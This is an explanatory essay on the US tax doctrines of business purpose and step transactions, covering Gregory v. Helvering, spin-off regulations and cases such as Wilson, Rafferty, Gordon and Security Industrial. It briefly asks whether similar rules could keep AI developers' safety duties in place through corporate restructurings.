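# Step-transaction and business-purpose doctrines, and whether a similar rule could keep AI safety duties in place through corporate restructurings

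## Tax-free reorganizations and the case of Gregory v. Helvering

Under the business-purpose requirement, a corporate reorganization receives favorable tax treatment only if it serves a real non-tax aim of the business. Under the step-transaction doctrine, a court treats formally separate steps as one transaction when they are closely enough linked. American courts developed both rules against taxpayers who had met the letter of a tax statute by artificial means. A similar problem arises outside tax, because a chain of lawful restructurings might let an activity continue without a duty that bound the original company. The duty may be a debt, a contract promise, or an AI developer's legal obligation to publish and follow a safety framework.

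Both doctrines go back to a dispute over one woman's income tax for 1928. The dispute is hard to follow without knowing how the law then taxed companies and their owners.

### Dividends, capital gains and reorganizations

A corporation pays tax on its profits, and its shareholders pay tax again on whatever part of the remainder it distributes to them as dividends. A shareholder who sells shares has a capital gain, which is the sale price less the "basis", roughly what she paid for the shares. In 1928 she had good reason to prefer a capital gain to a dividend. The whole dividend counted as income, with no deduction for the cost of the shares, and people with large incomes paid a graduated surtax on it. The tax on a gain from property held for more than two years was at most 12.5 percent.

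Tax on a gain is normally due when the owner sells or exchanges the property, a rule that suits mergers and divisions poorly. A shareholder whose company merges into another exchanges her old shares for new ones, but she receives no cash and still owns part of the same business. In 1921, in *United States v. Phellis* and *Rockefeller v. United States*, the Supreme Court nonetheless held that shareholders owed tax on the shares they received in a new company that had taken over some or all of the old one's business. Congress changed the rule in 1924 so that "ordinary business transactions will not be prevented", according to committee reports that Judge Learned Hand (1934) quoted in *Helvering v. Gregory*. A merger, transfer or division that qualifies for the resulting exemption is called a reorganization in tax law. The exemption only postpones the tax, because the shareholder carries her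 old basis over to the new shares and pays when she sells them.

One kind of reorganization is the spin-off, in which a company places part of its business in a subsidiary and distributes the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders. Two provisions of the Revenue Act of 1928 covered spin-offs. Section 112(i)(1)(B) defined a reorganization as any transfer of all or part of a corporation's assets to another corporation, so long as the transferring corporation or its stockholders controlled the recipient immediately afterwards. Section 112(g) exempted shareholders from tax when they received the recipient's shares "in pursuance of a plan of reorganization". Neither provision set a minimum life for the new corporation or required it to do any business.

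### The Averill Corporation, September 18 to 24, 1928

Nobody disputed the facts. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Gregory v. Helvering* (1935) sets them out, and the first ruling on the case, Steenhagen's *Gregory v. Commissioner* (1932), gives more of the figures.

Evelyn Gregory owned all 5,000 shares of the United Mortgage Corporation, which she had bought for $350,000 between 1920 and January 1928. United's assets included 1,000 shares of the Monitor Securities Corporation. United had paid $10,413.07 for them in 1922, according to the government's brief, as cited in Polito's critical article on the case, *Helvering v. Gregory* (2014). By September 1928 the Monitor shares were worth $133,333.33, and Gregory wanted the money for herself.

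The simplest way was for United to sell the Monitor shares and pay Gregory the proceeds. United would then have owed the 12 percent corporate tax on its gain, about $14,750 by Polito's calculation. Gregory would have owed surtax on the dividend, at least $18,300 even if she had no other income that year. Giving her the Monitor shares themselves would also have been a dividend. Shareholders who liquidated a company paid less tax, because the law treated what they received as payment for their shares, and so as a capital gain. Layser (2023), in *Weekly SSRN Tax Article Review and Roundup*, explains that Gregory could not simply liquidate United because it held other property that she did not want to take out.

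Gregory needed a company that held only the Monitor shares. On September 18, 1928, she had the Averill Corporation organized in Delaware. Two days later according to Steenhagen, or three according to the Supreme Court, United transferred the 1,000 Monitor shares to Averill, and Averill issued all of its own shares to Gregory. On September 24, Averill dissolved and distributed the Monitor shares to Gregory, who sold them the same day for $133,333.33. Averill did no other business, and nobody had intended it to.

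On her tax return, Gregory treated the transfer to Averill as a reorganization, so she owed no tax on receiving the Averill shares. She allocated $57,325.45 of her $350,000 basis in the United shares, a little over 16 percent, to the Averill shares in proportion to their value. This left a gain of $76,007.88 when Averill dissolved. She conceded that about a third of the gain did not qualify for the favorable rate, because she had bought 1,700 of her 5,000 United shares within the previous two years. By her account, United owed no tax.

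The Commissioner of Internal Revenue disregarded Averill and taxed Gregory as if United had paid her a dividend of $133,333.33, which increased her tax by $10,678.16. Lawyers describe such disputes as a conflict between form and substance. Form is the series of legal steps the parties took, under the names they gave them, and substance is what the steps accomplished. Gregory's transaction was in form a spin-off followed by a liquidation, but in substance the sole owner of a company had taken an asset out of it and sold it.

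### Three rulings

Gregory first won before the Board of Tax Appeals, the tribunal that then heard challenges to the Commissioner's assessments. On December 6, 1932, it held that her return was correct except on the two-year point she had conceded. Steenhagen, who wrote the opinion, saw no ground for ignoring Averill. It had issued shares, held property and distributed it, and its short life did not make it any less a corporation while it existed. He also argued that because an owner cannot deny her corporation's existence to escape a liability, the corporation should count when its existence helps her, and that a rule that costs the Treasury money in one case will bring it money in another. Congress had drafted the reorganization provisions in such detail that Steenhagen took them as "a literal expression of the taxing policy", with very little left for judges to fill in. The attraction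 of this view is that a taxpayer can work out from the statute what she will owe before she acts.

Hand, writing for the Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, reversed the Board on March 19, 1934. The Commissioner, by then Guy Helvering, had appealed, so his name came first in the case title. Hand accepted that anyone may arrange his affairs to keep his taxes low, and wrote that "there is not even a patriotic duty to increase one's taxes". If Congress had meant the definition to cover what Gregory did, her aim of saving tax would not matter. But he held that a transaction could fit the dictionary meaning of every word in the definition and still fall outside it, because a sentence can mean more than its separate words, "as a melody is more than the notes". He therefore looked to the purpose of the exemption. Congress wanted people in business to be able to combine and divide their holdings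 without being taxed, and assumed they would do so for reasons "germane to the conduct of the venture in hand", which did not include avoiding a shareholder's taxes.

Hand's best supporting authorities were two recent cases, Cortland Specialty (1932) and Pinellas Ice (1933), in which a company sold all its assets to another for cash and short-term notes. Those deals fit the literal definition of a merger, but the courts treated them as sales because the sellers had kept no lasting stake in the business. Hand also cited two provisions of the 1928 Act that taxed certain payments as dividends when they were equivalent to dividends or had the same effect. He took these as signs that a transaction's purpose could sometimes determine its tax treatment. This argument was weak because, as Polito points out, neither provision mentions purpose, and the Supreme Court decades later held purpose irrelevant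 under their modern counterparts.

The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously affirmed Hand's ruling on January 7, 1935, in a short opinion by Justice George Sutherland. Like Hand, Sutherland said that a taxpayer may reduce or avoid her taxes by means the law permits. The question, he wrote, was "whether what was done, apart from the tax motive," was what the statute intended. Section 112(g) exempted distributions under a "plan of reorganization", and Sutherland, in an argument Hand had not relied on, read those words to mean a plan to reorganize the business of a corporation. The company in this case was created to transfer a block of shares from one owner to another, did nothing else, and was then dissolved. Sutherland concluded that the operation was a conveyance of shares to Gregory, "masquerading as a corporate reorganization".

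Hand and Sutherland agree on the result and on a taxpayer's right to plan to reduce taxes. Hand asks what Congress was trying to make possible and reads a limit into the statute's definition of a reorganization. Sutherland spends most of his opinion on what happened in September 1928, and concludes that it was not a "reorganization" as the statute used the word. A judge who follows Hand has to be confident about why the legislature wrote the provision. Sutherland's approach depends less on legislative purpose and more on who did what and when, which is often easier to prove.

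Sutherland's claim to have put motive aside is not quite convincing, because his account of what occurred depends on a "preconceived plan" and on what Averill's creators intended from the beginning. He is best read as ignoring the wish to save tax and asking whether any business purpose remained. There was none in Gregory's case, so neither court had to decide how much of a business reason would have been enough.

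### Avoidance, evasion and the mood of 1934

Both courts left tax avoidance lawful. Evasion means breaking the law to owe less, such as by hiding income or reporting a loss that never happened, and it is a crime. Avoidance means using legal steps to owe less. *Forgotten Lives and Universal Lessons* (Likhovski, 2017) places it in a grey area between evasion and full compliance. Gregory's case involved avoidance. The parties agreed on the facts, and the Commissioner asked only for unpaid tax. Gregory lost because her steps did not have the tax consequence she claimed. Hand used the terms more loosely, writing of a desire "to avoid, or, if one choose, to evade" taxation, as if the two words were interchangeable.

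Much of the public did not accept the distinction either. In May 1933 Ferdinand Pecora, counsel to a Senate committee investigating Wall Street, revealed that the banker J.P. Morgan Jr. had paid no US income tax for 1931 or 1932. Morgan had broken no law, as Tax Notes' *Pecora Hearings Spark Tax Morality, Tax Reform Debate* (2003) recounts; his firm's losses in the crash had wiped out his taxable income. The public was still outraged, and within weeks Congress tightened the rules on deducting losses. The government then accused Andrew Mellon, a former Secretary of the Treasury, of cheating it out of $716,000 in tax for 1931 through fake stock transfers and bogus losses, but a grand jury refused to indict him, as Time reported.

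Likhovski (2004), in *The Duke and the Lady*, argues that this political climate was one major factor in Hand's decision, and counts the internal development of legal doctrine among the other causes. The timing fits, since the scandals unfolded in the months and weeks before he ruled. The opinion neither confirms nor refutes the idea. Hand mentions no scandal, and in Cortland Specialty, a year before Morgan testified, his court had already put the purpose of a reorganization provision above its wording.

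The duke in Likhovski's title is the Duke of Westminster. His solicitors drew up a deed that turned his gardener's weekly wages into an annual payment in weekly instalments, which reduced the Duke's tax. Four months after Gregory, Britain's highest court, the House of Lords, faced much the same problem in *Inland Revenue Commissioners v Duke of Westminster* (1935) and put legal form ahead of substance. Lord Tomlin rejected the notion that a court in a tax case may ignore the legal position in favor of "the substance of the matter". The court therefore classified the payments according to the deed.

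### From one case to three doctrines

Gregory settled the meaning of one definition in the 1928 Act, but later courts and officials read it much more broadly. Elkins (2024), in an article also titled *Gregory v. Helvering*, calls the case the "intellectual godfather" of all the doctrines that restrict tax planning. A Treasury regulation on confidential tax shelters cites the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion as an example of a principle that applies throughout tax law.

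The business-purpose requirement comes most directly from Gregory. Judge Hand required a reason related to the business, and this became a general condition for tax-free treatment as a reorganization.

The step-transaction doctrine owes more to the Commissioner's approach than to Hand's. The Commissioner had collapsed the steps, treating them as a single transaction in which United paid Monitor shares to its owner. Sutherland's references to a preconceived plan and to "the whole undertaking" fit this approach, and courts have since developed three tests for deciding when steps belong together. Hand, though, expressly declined to collapse the steps. He wrote that Averill had existed, that title to the Monitor shares had passed to it, and that Gregory had become its shareholder. The steps were real, and "their only defect" was that they did not amount to a reorganization. Without that status,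 the Averill shares were themselves a taxable dividend on the day Gregory received them. Both methods produced the same tax for her because Averill held only the Monitor shares. Had Averill owned a business with its own debts and contracts, it would have mattered a great deal whether a court ignored the company or only denied the transaction reorganization status.

The economic substance doctrine extends the idea beyond reorganizations. It denies tax benefits to transactions that change nothing meaningful apart from tax, and Congress has since codified it in section 7701(o) of the tax code. An early example is the Second Circuit's 1960 decision in *Robert M. Diggs and Clara C. Diggs v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*. The taxpayer had borrowed so heavily against an investment that his only remaining profit was $3,463, which he would receive in thirty-six years. The court looked for "economic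 substance, or business purpose" and could find no motive except tax avoidance. The case involved no corporate reorganization, but the court relied on earlier decisions that rested on Gregory. The court's phrase also shows that the doctrines overlap. A step without a business purpose is a natural candidate for collapsing, and a transaction made up of such steps will often lack economic substance too.

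Elkins believes that this line of cases began with a misreading. As Layser summarizes the argument, the reorganization provisions gave Gregory no tax advantage and only let her divide United in two. Her saving came from the capital gains rate and the rule on liquidations, which taxpayers at the time used without being accused of abuse. Congress removed the difference in rates in 2003 by extending capital gains rates to qualified dividends. Elkins suggests that it might have acted sooner if the courts had exposed the problem by letting Gregory win. He is right about the source of the lower rate, but the claim that the reorganization provisions did nothing for her is hard to reconcile with Hand's last point, because only section 112(g) kept the Averill shares from being taxed to her as a dividend.

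Polito also makes a deeper objection. Hand assumed that the law had a single purpose, to tax corporate profits once in the company's hands and again in the shareholder's, and that any escape from the second tax needed a justification. Polito argues that the tax statutes were always a compromise between people who wanted that result and people who did not, and that the best evidence of a compromise is its wording. Hand quoted the committee reports on "ordinary business transactions" but left out a passage promising rules definite enough for a taxpayer to know her liability in advance. Polito's epigraph is Hand's own warning that a judge who guesses at what a government would have intended comes "very close to substituting what he himself thinks right".

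Sutherland's reading of "plan of reorganization" answers part of this criticism, since it ties the requirement to words that Congress enacted. Polito mainly criticizes Hand's opinion and does not ask the courts to overrule Gregory v. Helvering. The business-purpose requirement is now in a Treasury regulation, Congress has passed up many chances to repeal it, and the modern statute on spin-offs contains further conditions that Gregory's transaction would not have met.

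## The requirement of a business purpose

The Treasury Department has written the business-purpose requirement into two regulations. The first, section 1.368-1 of the Code of Federal Regulations, covers reorganizations in general. It limits the reorganization provisions to exchanges that "business exigencies" require, and taxpayers must satisfy both the provisions' wording and "their underlying assumptions and purposes". A sale is therefore still treated as a sale even if the parties have set up the mechanics of a reorganization around it. The regulation also excludes a device that has no business or corporate purpose and merely takes the form of a reorganization, which is roughly how Sutherland described the Averill Corporation.

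The law firm Wood LLP warns that a transaction can nominally meet the business-purpose requirement and still lose reorganization treatment if its net effect is to pay a dividend.

The requirement matters most in spin-offs. A merger usually needs the agreement of two sets of owners, who are unlikely to combine their businesses without a commercial reason. In a spin-off the same people own everything before and after, and they need nobody else's consent.

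Section 355 of the tax code now governs spin-offs. If a spin-off qualifies, the shareholders owe no tax on receiving the subsidiary's shares, and the parent owes none on any rise in those shares' value. Now that most dividends are taxed at the same rates as capital gains, the parent's exemption is often worth more than the shareholders'. To qualify, parent and subsidiary must each run an active business with a five-year history, and the owners must not have used the transaction principally as a "device" for distributing profits. Section 355 does not mention a business purpose. Courts took the requirement from Gregory, and the Treasury set out its current details in Regulation 1.355-2(b) in 1989.

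### What counts as a corporate purpose

That regulation, published in the Code of Federal Regulations as *Limitations* (2004), allows a spin-off to qualify only if one or more corporate business purposes motivated it "in whole or substantial part". A corporate business purpose is a real and substantial aim, other than saving federal tax, that is "germane to the business" of the parent, the subsidiary or their corporate group. Hand used "germane" in the same way in 1934.

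In the simplest of the regulation's eight examples, an oil company loses an antitrust case and has to give up a business it bought six years earlier. It puts the business in a new company and distributes that company's shares. Complying with the court's order counts as the business purpose.

Saving state tax is harder to classify, because state tax laws often copy the federal one. It does not count as a business purpose if the same step cuts both taxes for similar reasons and the federal saving is about as large as the state saving or larger. Without this rule, a company could present almost any federal tax plan as a state tax plan.

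A shareholder's personal aims do not count either. The exemption exists so that owners can reorganize a business. An owner who wants to take property out of the company for her own reasons is in much the same position as one who receives a dividend, which is taxed however she plans to use it. In a company with few owners, though, personal and corporate aims can be almost impossible to separate. In one example, two unrelated people own equal shares of a company that makes furniture and sells jewelry. Each cares about only one of the businesses, so they split the company and each takes one. Both want this for personal reasons, but each business should also do better under an owner who gives it full attention, so the regulation accepts the purpose as corporate.

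### Why the separation itself must serve the purpose

The business purpose has to explain why the subsidiary's shares were distributed, not only why the subsidiary was created, because shareholders receive property through the distribution.

In one of the examples, a company makes toys and candy. Its shareholders want to protect the candy business from the risks of the toy business, so the company moves the toy business into a subsidiary and distributes the subsidiary's shares to them. The aim is sensible, but the company achieves it as soon as the toy business is in a separate corporation. The spin-off fails the requirement because distributing the shares does nothing more to protect the candy business.

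An aim also does not support a spin-off if the company could have achieved it through another nontaxable transaction that did not distribute a subsidiary's shares and was neither impractical nor unduly expensive. If that aim was the company's only stated purpose, the distribution has no business purpose.

Two of the examples reach opposite results because of one difference in the facts. In both, a regulated company owns a profitable unregulated subsidiary. The commission that sets the company's rates starts counting the subsidiary's income, which lowers what the company may charge its customers, so the company distributes the subsidiary's shares. If the commission counts only the income of the company and its subsidiaries, the spin-off fails the business-purpose requirement, because the owners could have solved the problem by putting both businesses side by side under a new holding company.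 If the commission counts the income of the whole corporate group, a holding company would not help, and the spin-off meets the requirement.

In that last case, the company's whole purpose is to escape a regulator's rule, which counts as a valid business purpose in tax law because the definition excludes federal tax saving but not other kinds of avoidance. A developer that spun off a unit to escape an AI safety duty could also satisfy this definition, so a rule meant to preserve such duties could not use it unchanged.

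### Two families who lost

Two appeals courts worked out much of this before 1989, in cases about small family companies.

The Ninth Circuit's *Commissioner of Internal Revenue v. Wilson* (1965) concerned two brothers, Marne and Lyle Wilson, who owned the company that ran their late father's furniture store. The Tax Court explained in its earlier ruling, *Wilson v. Commissioner*, that by the mid-1950s the store was selling much of its furniture on credit, mostly under contracts that gave customers up to 24 months to pay. In 1958 the company moved the contracts it held and a car into a new subsidiary, Wil-Plan, and distributed Wil-Plan shares worth $69,020.07 to each brother. The company had accumulated profits of $48,889.98, and the Commissioner assessed each brother about $11,000 in additional tax.

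The brothers offered three business reasons for creating Wil-Plan. The Tax Court, the successor to the Board of Tax Appeals, found that none had been a genuine motive. But it believed one brother's testimony that they had not been trying to save tax, and it ruled in their favor. The Ninth Circuit took the finding about the three reasons to mean that the brothers had thought of those reasons only after the dispute began.

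The Ninth Circuit accepted both findings and reversed the decision. Judge Madden, who wrote the opinion, held that a spin-off without a business reason is taxable even if nobody had a tax motive. The brothers now held shares in a company full of customer debts, which they could turn into cash at capital gains rates whenever they liked. Madden thought this unfair to shareholders who paid full tax on their dividends. He also doubted that so much tax should depend "solely upon what goes on in someone's mind". That doubt is in some tension with his rule, because a business purpose is also in someone's mind. In practice, an owner must show a positive business reason, and gains nothing by proving that she never thought about tax.

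Joseph Rafferty and his wife owned a steel-processing company in Longmeadow, Massachusetts. In 1960, on his accountant's suggestion, the company transferred its land and buildings to a new subsidiary, Teragram Realty, and leased them back for ten years at $42,000 a year. In August 1965 the steel company distributed the Teragram shares to the couple. Rafferty had a sincere reason for the distribution. He had nine children, and he expected his sons to join the steel business but wanted to keep his daughters and future sons-in-law out of its management. He planned to give the daughters Teragram shares, which would bring them a steady income.

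The Tax Court accepted this as a business purpose but taxed the couple on another ground. In the First Circuit's *Rafferty v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1971), Judge McEntee called the purpose personal. The Raffertys had argued that they were protecting the steel business from interference by sons-in-law, and cited *Coady*, where the owners had divided a company after a serious falling-out. McEntee distinguished *Coady* because the quarrel there had already happened and was endangering the business. The Raffertys were guarding against a possible future problem, and they could largely control whether it arose.

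McEntee accepted that personal motives could support a spin-off that looked like a device for paying out profits, but only if they were "germane to the continuance of the corporate business". He then considered whether an ordinary dividend would have worked just as well. The steel company had never paid one, and its retained profits had grown from about $331,000 in 1959 to $535,000 in 1965. It could have paid a cash dividend, and the couple could have invested what was left after tax for their daughters. Teragram's buildings would have been easy to sell, and selling them would not have weakened the family's control of the steel business, which had long leases on them at fixed rents. McEntee concluded that the Raffertys had failed to show that the spin-off was not a device. They also failed the active-business condition, since Teragram had done little before 1965 except collect rent from its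 parent.

Teragram still owned its buildings when the case reached the First Circuit, and the Wilsons had not tried to sell or liquidate Wil-Plan. Both families still lost, because they had put easily saleable assets into their own hands and could not give a business reason for it.

### How companies prove a purpose

The taxpayer has the burden of proof, so companies prepare their evidence long before any audit. In *Documenting Business Purpose After IRS' 10th Circ. Win* (2026), Carina Federico and Starling Marshall, former trial attorneys in the Justice Department's Tax Division, list records to keep, including the formal reorganization plan, financial projections from before and after the transaction, and a record of the alternatives the company considered. They also recommend naming an executive who can explain what business problem the transaction was meant to solve. The paper is about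 the economic substance doctrine, but the same records would help defend a spin-off.

They stress that the company should state the same purpose in every document, including tax opinions, slide decks, correspondence, board papers and press releases. Different people write these documents for different readers, which makes them useful to an examiner looking for inconsistencies. If the directors approved a spin-off to raise capital, but the advisers' slides from a month earlier discussed only tax, the company will have trouble explaining the difference.

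Some of the best evidence comes from outside the company's files. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, the more a spin-off looks like a device for distributing profits, the stronger its business purpose has to be. The strength of a purpose depends on how much it matters to the success of the business, how urgent it is, and whether outsiders or events beyond the company's control prompted the transaction. In one example, a restaurant company's subsidiary holds a franchise that is about to expire, and the franchisor has stopped renewing franchises for subsidiaries of companies that also work with its competitors. The subsidiary will lose the franchise unless the parent separates from it, and keeping the franchise is a strong enough purpose to outweigh the signs of a device.

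Even a strong purpose covers only the steps it explains. In another example, a new state law forbids affiliated companies to run both regulated and unregulated businesses, so a parent has to give up its unregulated subsidiary. It first moves spare cash into the subsidiary. The law explains the separation but not the cash transfer, and the whole transaction counts as a device.

A later sale of shares in either company is also evidence of a device, and stronger evidence if the sale is large or comes soon after the spin-off. If the parties negotiated or agreed on the sale before the spin-off, it is "substantial evidence" under the regulation. Even without a contract, a sale ordinarily counts as prearranged if the buyer and seller had discussed it and could reasonably expect it.

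In one example, a warehouse company's most valuable employee threatens to leave unless he can buy a large stake, which he cannot afford while the company also owns a transport subsidiary. The company distributes the subsidiary's shares to its owner, who then sells the employee some of his own shares in the warehouse company. Keeping the employee is a real business need, but the company could have met it by issuing him new shares. Because the owner sold his own shares instead, he received the money, and the transaction counts as a device.

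A company does not have to achieve its purpose, however. In *Rev. Rul. 2003-55* (2003), the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) considered a public company that spun off a subsidiary so that the subsidiary could raise capital, but an unexpected change in circumstances prevented it from doing so. The IRS accepted the purpose because the regulation concerns what motivated the spin-off at the time. Later events can show that a stated purpose was never genuine, but failure to achieve the purpose is not enough on its own to show this.

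### What the IRS asks before a spin-off

A company that wants more certainty can ask the IRS for a private letter ruling, a written decision on how the tax law applies to a planned transaction. The main instructions for spin-offs are in the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2017-52* (2017), which began as a pilot program due to end in 2019 but is still in use. It is now used together with *Rev. Proc. 2025-30* (2025), which deals largely with the parent's debts and replaced stricter guidance from 2024.

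The applicant must describe the facts that bear on its business purpose and declare that the purposes it describes motivated the distribution "in whole or substantial part". It must also describe every other transaction in the same plan, any planned acquisition of half or more of either company, and the dealings it expects between the two companies after the distribution. These facts must be in the body of the request. The IRS can revoke a ruling if the applicant misstated or omitted a controlling fact, and it checks only the body of the request for this.

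Even after the company discloses all this, the IRS will not tell it whether its purpose is good enough. The 2017 procedure allows a ruling on a significant legal question about the requirement, but not on an issue that is "inherently factual", and whether a purpose really motivated a spin-off is a factual question. In *Private Letter Ruling 202530003* (2025), for instance, the IRS ruled on a nonprofit corporation's spin-offs but noted that it had "made no determination" on business purpose.

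In March 2026, the New York State Bar Association Tax Section's *Report on Section 355 Private Letter Ruling Policies* (2026) urged the IRS to resume rulings on single significant issues, which it had stopped in 2024. The IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2026-21* (2026) restored these rulings for requests received after May 5, but kept its ban on ruling whether a spin-off has a business purpose. Companies and their lawyers therefore have to decide that themselves, and the IRS reviews their judgment only if it audits the transaction.

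### Mixed and manufactured purposes

A business purpose is easy to write down, which is the requirement's obvious weakness. Most large transactions also have several purposes, and tax is commonly one of them. The regulation allows this as long as a business purpose is a "substantial part" of the motivation. It sets no percentage for "substantial", and a company that would never have acted without the tax saving might still pass.

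In the regulation's example of mixed motives, a company spins off a subsidiary partly to save federal and state tax and partly so that a key employee can buy shares in the subsidiary, which state law would otherwise prevent. The spin-off qualifies if the need to let the employee buy shares substantially motivated it. The IRS or a court may consider the potential federal tax saving when deciding whether it did. A very large saving is therefore suspicious when the business need is minor, but comparing the two is much less helpful when both are large.

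Business purposes that companies invent are a harder problem. Federico and Marshall advise companies to avoid project names that "denote a tax objective". This is sensible advice for a company with a real business reason, but it is just as useful to a company that has none. In the case that prompted their article, Liberty Global conceded that it had acted only for tax reasons, but few companies will make that concession.

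Defenders of the requirement can reply that documents from the time and the owners' later conduct often contradict an invented purpose. This reply is strong when owners invent the purpose after the fact, as the Wilsons apparently did. It is weaker when a company has good advisers from the start, because the company writes most of the evidence about its own motives. Keeping many documents consistent over months is difficult, but a careful company can do it.

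Later conduct is harder to fake, but someone has to check it. Regulations proposed in 2025 would have required companies to file reports for five years after a spin-off, according to Bloomberg Tax's *IRS Withdrawing Spinoff Rule Plans Eases Some Corporate Burdens* (2025). The IRS withdrew them that September after mostly critical comments, as The Tax Adviser noted in *IRS withdraws prop. regs. affecting corporate spinoff transactions* (2025). As the Wilson and Rafferty cases show, owners may also leave the assets where they are for years, so their conduct does not contradict the purpose they claimed.

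The requirement is more robust where it does not depend on anyone's honesty. The candy company will fail the test even if flawless board minutes record its purpose, because the distribution did nothing to serve that purpose. Rafferty's sincerity did not help him, since a cash dividend would have served his daughters equally well. A court can check this by comparing what the company did with what it needed to do. But this also means that some people with no thought of avoiding tax will owe it, as the Wilsons did. The comparison also cannot catch a company that genuinely needs to separate two businesses but cares mainly about the tax saving, and the words "substantial part" entitle that company to the exemption.

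## Three tests for treating several steps as one

Before a court can treat several steps as one transaction for tax purposes, it has to decide which steps belong together. This is hard because almost any two of a company's transactions have some connection. In the U.S. Tax Court's *Penrod, Robert A., et al. v. Comm* (1987), Judge Simpson wrote that no test for this had won universal acceptance. He described three that courts use as alternatives: whether anyone had a binding commitment to take the later steps, whether the steps depended on each other, and whether the parties intended the end result from the start. He called the first the narrowest and the last the most far-reaching.

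The step-transaction doctrine can also favor taxpayers, who sometimes ask a court to treat their own steps as one because they would owe less tax on the combined transaction.

### A binding commitment

Under the narrowest test, two steps count as one only if someone was already legally obliged to take the second when the first happened. The test comes from *Commissioner v. Gordon* (1968), a U.S. Supreme Court case about a two-stage spin-off.

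In 1961 the American Telephone and Telegraph Company owned about 90 percent of Pacific Telephone and Telegraph, which ran the telephone service in California, Oregon, Washington and Idaho. Pacific moved its business outside California into a new company, Pacific Northwest Bell. Pacific needed cash, so it gave its shareholders rights to buy Northwest's shares below the market price instead of giving them the shares outright. It sold about 57 percent of the shares in autumn 1961, for six rights and $16 each, and offered the other 43 percent in June 1963.

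The Gordons, minority shareholders in Pacific, paid $4,096 for 256 Northwest shares on October 5, 1961. The shares traded at an average of $26 that day, so the couple's shares were worth about $2,560 more than they paid, and the Commissioner taxed the difference as a dividend. The Gordons relied on section 355, which exempts a spin-off only if the parent distributes all its shares in the subsidiary, or enough to give 80 percent control. The 1961 round fell well short of that, but the two rounds together covered all the shares. The Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit accepted that the two rounds were one distribution.

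The U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Justice Harlan reasoned that income tax is calculated year by year. The Gordons owed a return for 1961, and they could not have completed it correctly if the nature of the first round depended on what Pacific might do in 1963. Harlan accepted that a company could give up a subsidiary over more than one tax year. But he wrote that for one transaction to be called a first step, "there must be a binding commitment to take the later steps". Pacific had told its shareholders only that it expected to offer the remaining shares within about three years, as and when it needed capital, and had not promised an amount, date or price.

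This test gives taxpayers certainty because a judge can apply it by reading contracts, without asking what anyone intended. But parties who want their steps treated separately can easily avoid it by leaving the second one out of the contract. Silverman (2014), in *Recent Developments in the Step Transaction Doctrine*, observes that this carries little business risk if the parties share the same tax goal or have a common owner. A stranger might back out of an unwritten second step, but a subsidiary will do what its parent tells it. A company that moved assets among its own subsidiaries to leave a debt or a safety duty behind would not need a contract either, so a rule modelled on this test would seldom catch it.

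Courts have used the test mainly when the steps are far apart in time or when taxpayers ask to have their own steps joined. Grossberg (2018), in *Attacking Tax Shelters*, notes that in *Linton v. United States* (2011) the Ninth Circuit reserved it for transactions that span several years. Some courts and scholars also hold taxpayers to it when they make such a request, while letting the IRS use any of the three tests. *Gordon* involved both a transaction that spanned several years and a taxpayer request to join its steps.

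### Steps that would be fruitless alone

Under the interdependence test, a court treats steps as one if they depend on each other so closely that the "legal relations" one step creates would be "fruitless" unless the parties completed the others. Hobbet, in *The Step Transaction Doctrine and Its Effect on Corporate Transactions*, traces this usual wording to a 1937 essay by Randolph Paul and Philip Zimet. Legal relations are the rights and obligations a step creates, such as ownership of shares or a duty to repay a loan. The court has to imagine that the parties stopped after the first step, and ask whether that step would still have been of any use to them.

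In *American Bantam Car Co. v. Commissioner* (1948), the owners of some business assets transferred them to a new corporation in exchange for its shares. The law exempted such a transfer from tax if the transferors controlled the corporation immediately afterwards. Their plan also provided for a sale of shares to the public, and the underwriter who handled it later received shares as his fee. The company argued that the steps were a single transaction, so the original owners had ended up without control and the exemption did not apply. It had reason to argue this because a company that receives assets in a taxable transfer can often claim a higher basis in them, and so larger deductions in later years. The Tax Court refused to join the steps because they were not interdependent. The corporation could own and use the assets even if the public never bought a share.

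*Redding v. Commissioner* involved another spin-off by means of rights. According to Quimbee's *Redding v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue*, a water company gave its shareholders rights to buy shares in a company called Shorewood. Two rights and $5 bought one share, which was worth more than $5. The Tax Court treated the distribution of the rights and the distribution of the shares as one transaction, which made it eligible for the exemption. In 1980 the Seventh Circuit quoted Paul and Zimet's formula and reversed the decision. The rights were not fruitless alone, because they were transferable and a market had developed, so shareholders who didn't want Shorewood shares could sell the rights for cash.

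The steps did depend on each other in *Security Industrial Insurance Co. v. United States* (1983), which Grossberg discusses at length. E.J. Ourso ran an insurer, Security, that grew by buying its rivals. In January 1971 his holding company bought all the shares of one rival, Southern Life, with borrowed money. It then liquidated Southern and passed the policies and assets to Security. Later that year it did the same with another insurer. The taxpayer argued that each deal was a purchase of shares followed by a tax-free reorganization among companies already under the same owner. The Fifth Circuit asked whether each step had "a reasoned economic justification standing alone" and found that none did. The holding company could repay the loan only with money from the liquidation and the agreements with Security, so it could not have bought the shares without the later steps. The court treated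 each deal as a purchase of assets for cash.

Hobbet doubts that a judge can apply the test without asking about anyone's aims, though its wording suggests this is possible. A step can be fruitful only in relation to some purpose, and the judge has to decide whether to use the purpose of the step or of the whole plan. In practice the test often becomes a business-purpose requirement for each step. In *Nye* (1968), a taxpayer formed a corporation one day and sold business assets to it the next. His only explanation was that he wanted protection from credit risks, which was a reason for the whole plan but not for either step, and the Tax Court treated the two steps as one. In *Zachry* (1967), a company transferred an oil payment to a new subsidiary in exchange for its shares. The subsidiary borrowed against the payment and used the cash to buy preferred shares in its parent. The court found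 an independent business reason for each step, but Hobbet considers its reasoning unpersuasive.

An owner can therefore defeat the test by giving each step a purpose of its own. Silverman warns that any independent purpose served by an intermediate step may be enough. The test also makes judges guess about events that never happened, such as whether Ourso would have bought Southern Life if he could not liquidate it. The loan documents made that question easy to answer, but most companies do not leave such clear evidence.

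### One plan from the start

The end result test treats steps as one if they were parts of a single transaction "intended from the outset" to reach the final result. It can apply even if nobody was under an obligation and the first step was useful in itself. The case usually cited for the test is *King Enter. Inc. v. U.S.* (1969), decided by the U.S. Court of Claims.

King Enterprises was one of eleven shareholders in Tenco, which made instant coffee. On September 3, 1959, the shareholders agreed to sell their Tenco shares to the juice company Minute Maid for cash, promissory notes and Minute Maid shares. King received about $521,000 in cash and notes, and Minute Maid shares worth $541,717. In December, Minute Maid's directors approved merging Tenco into Minute Maid, and the companies merged the following spring.

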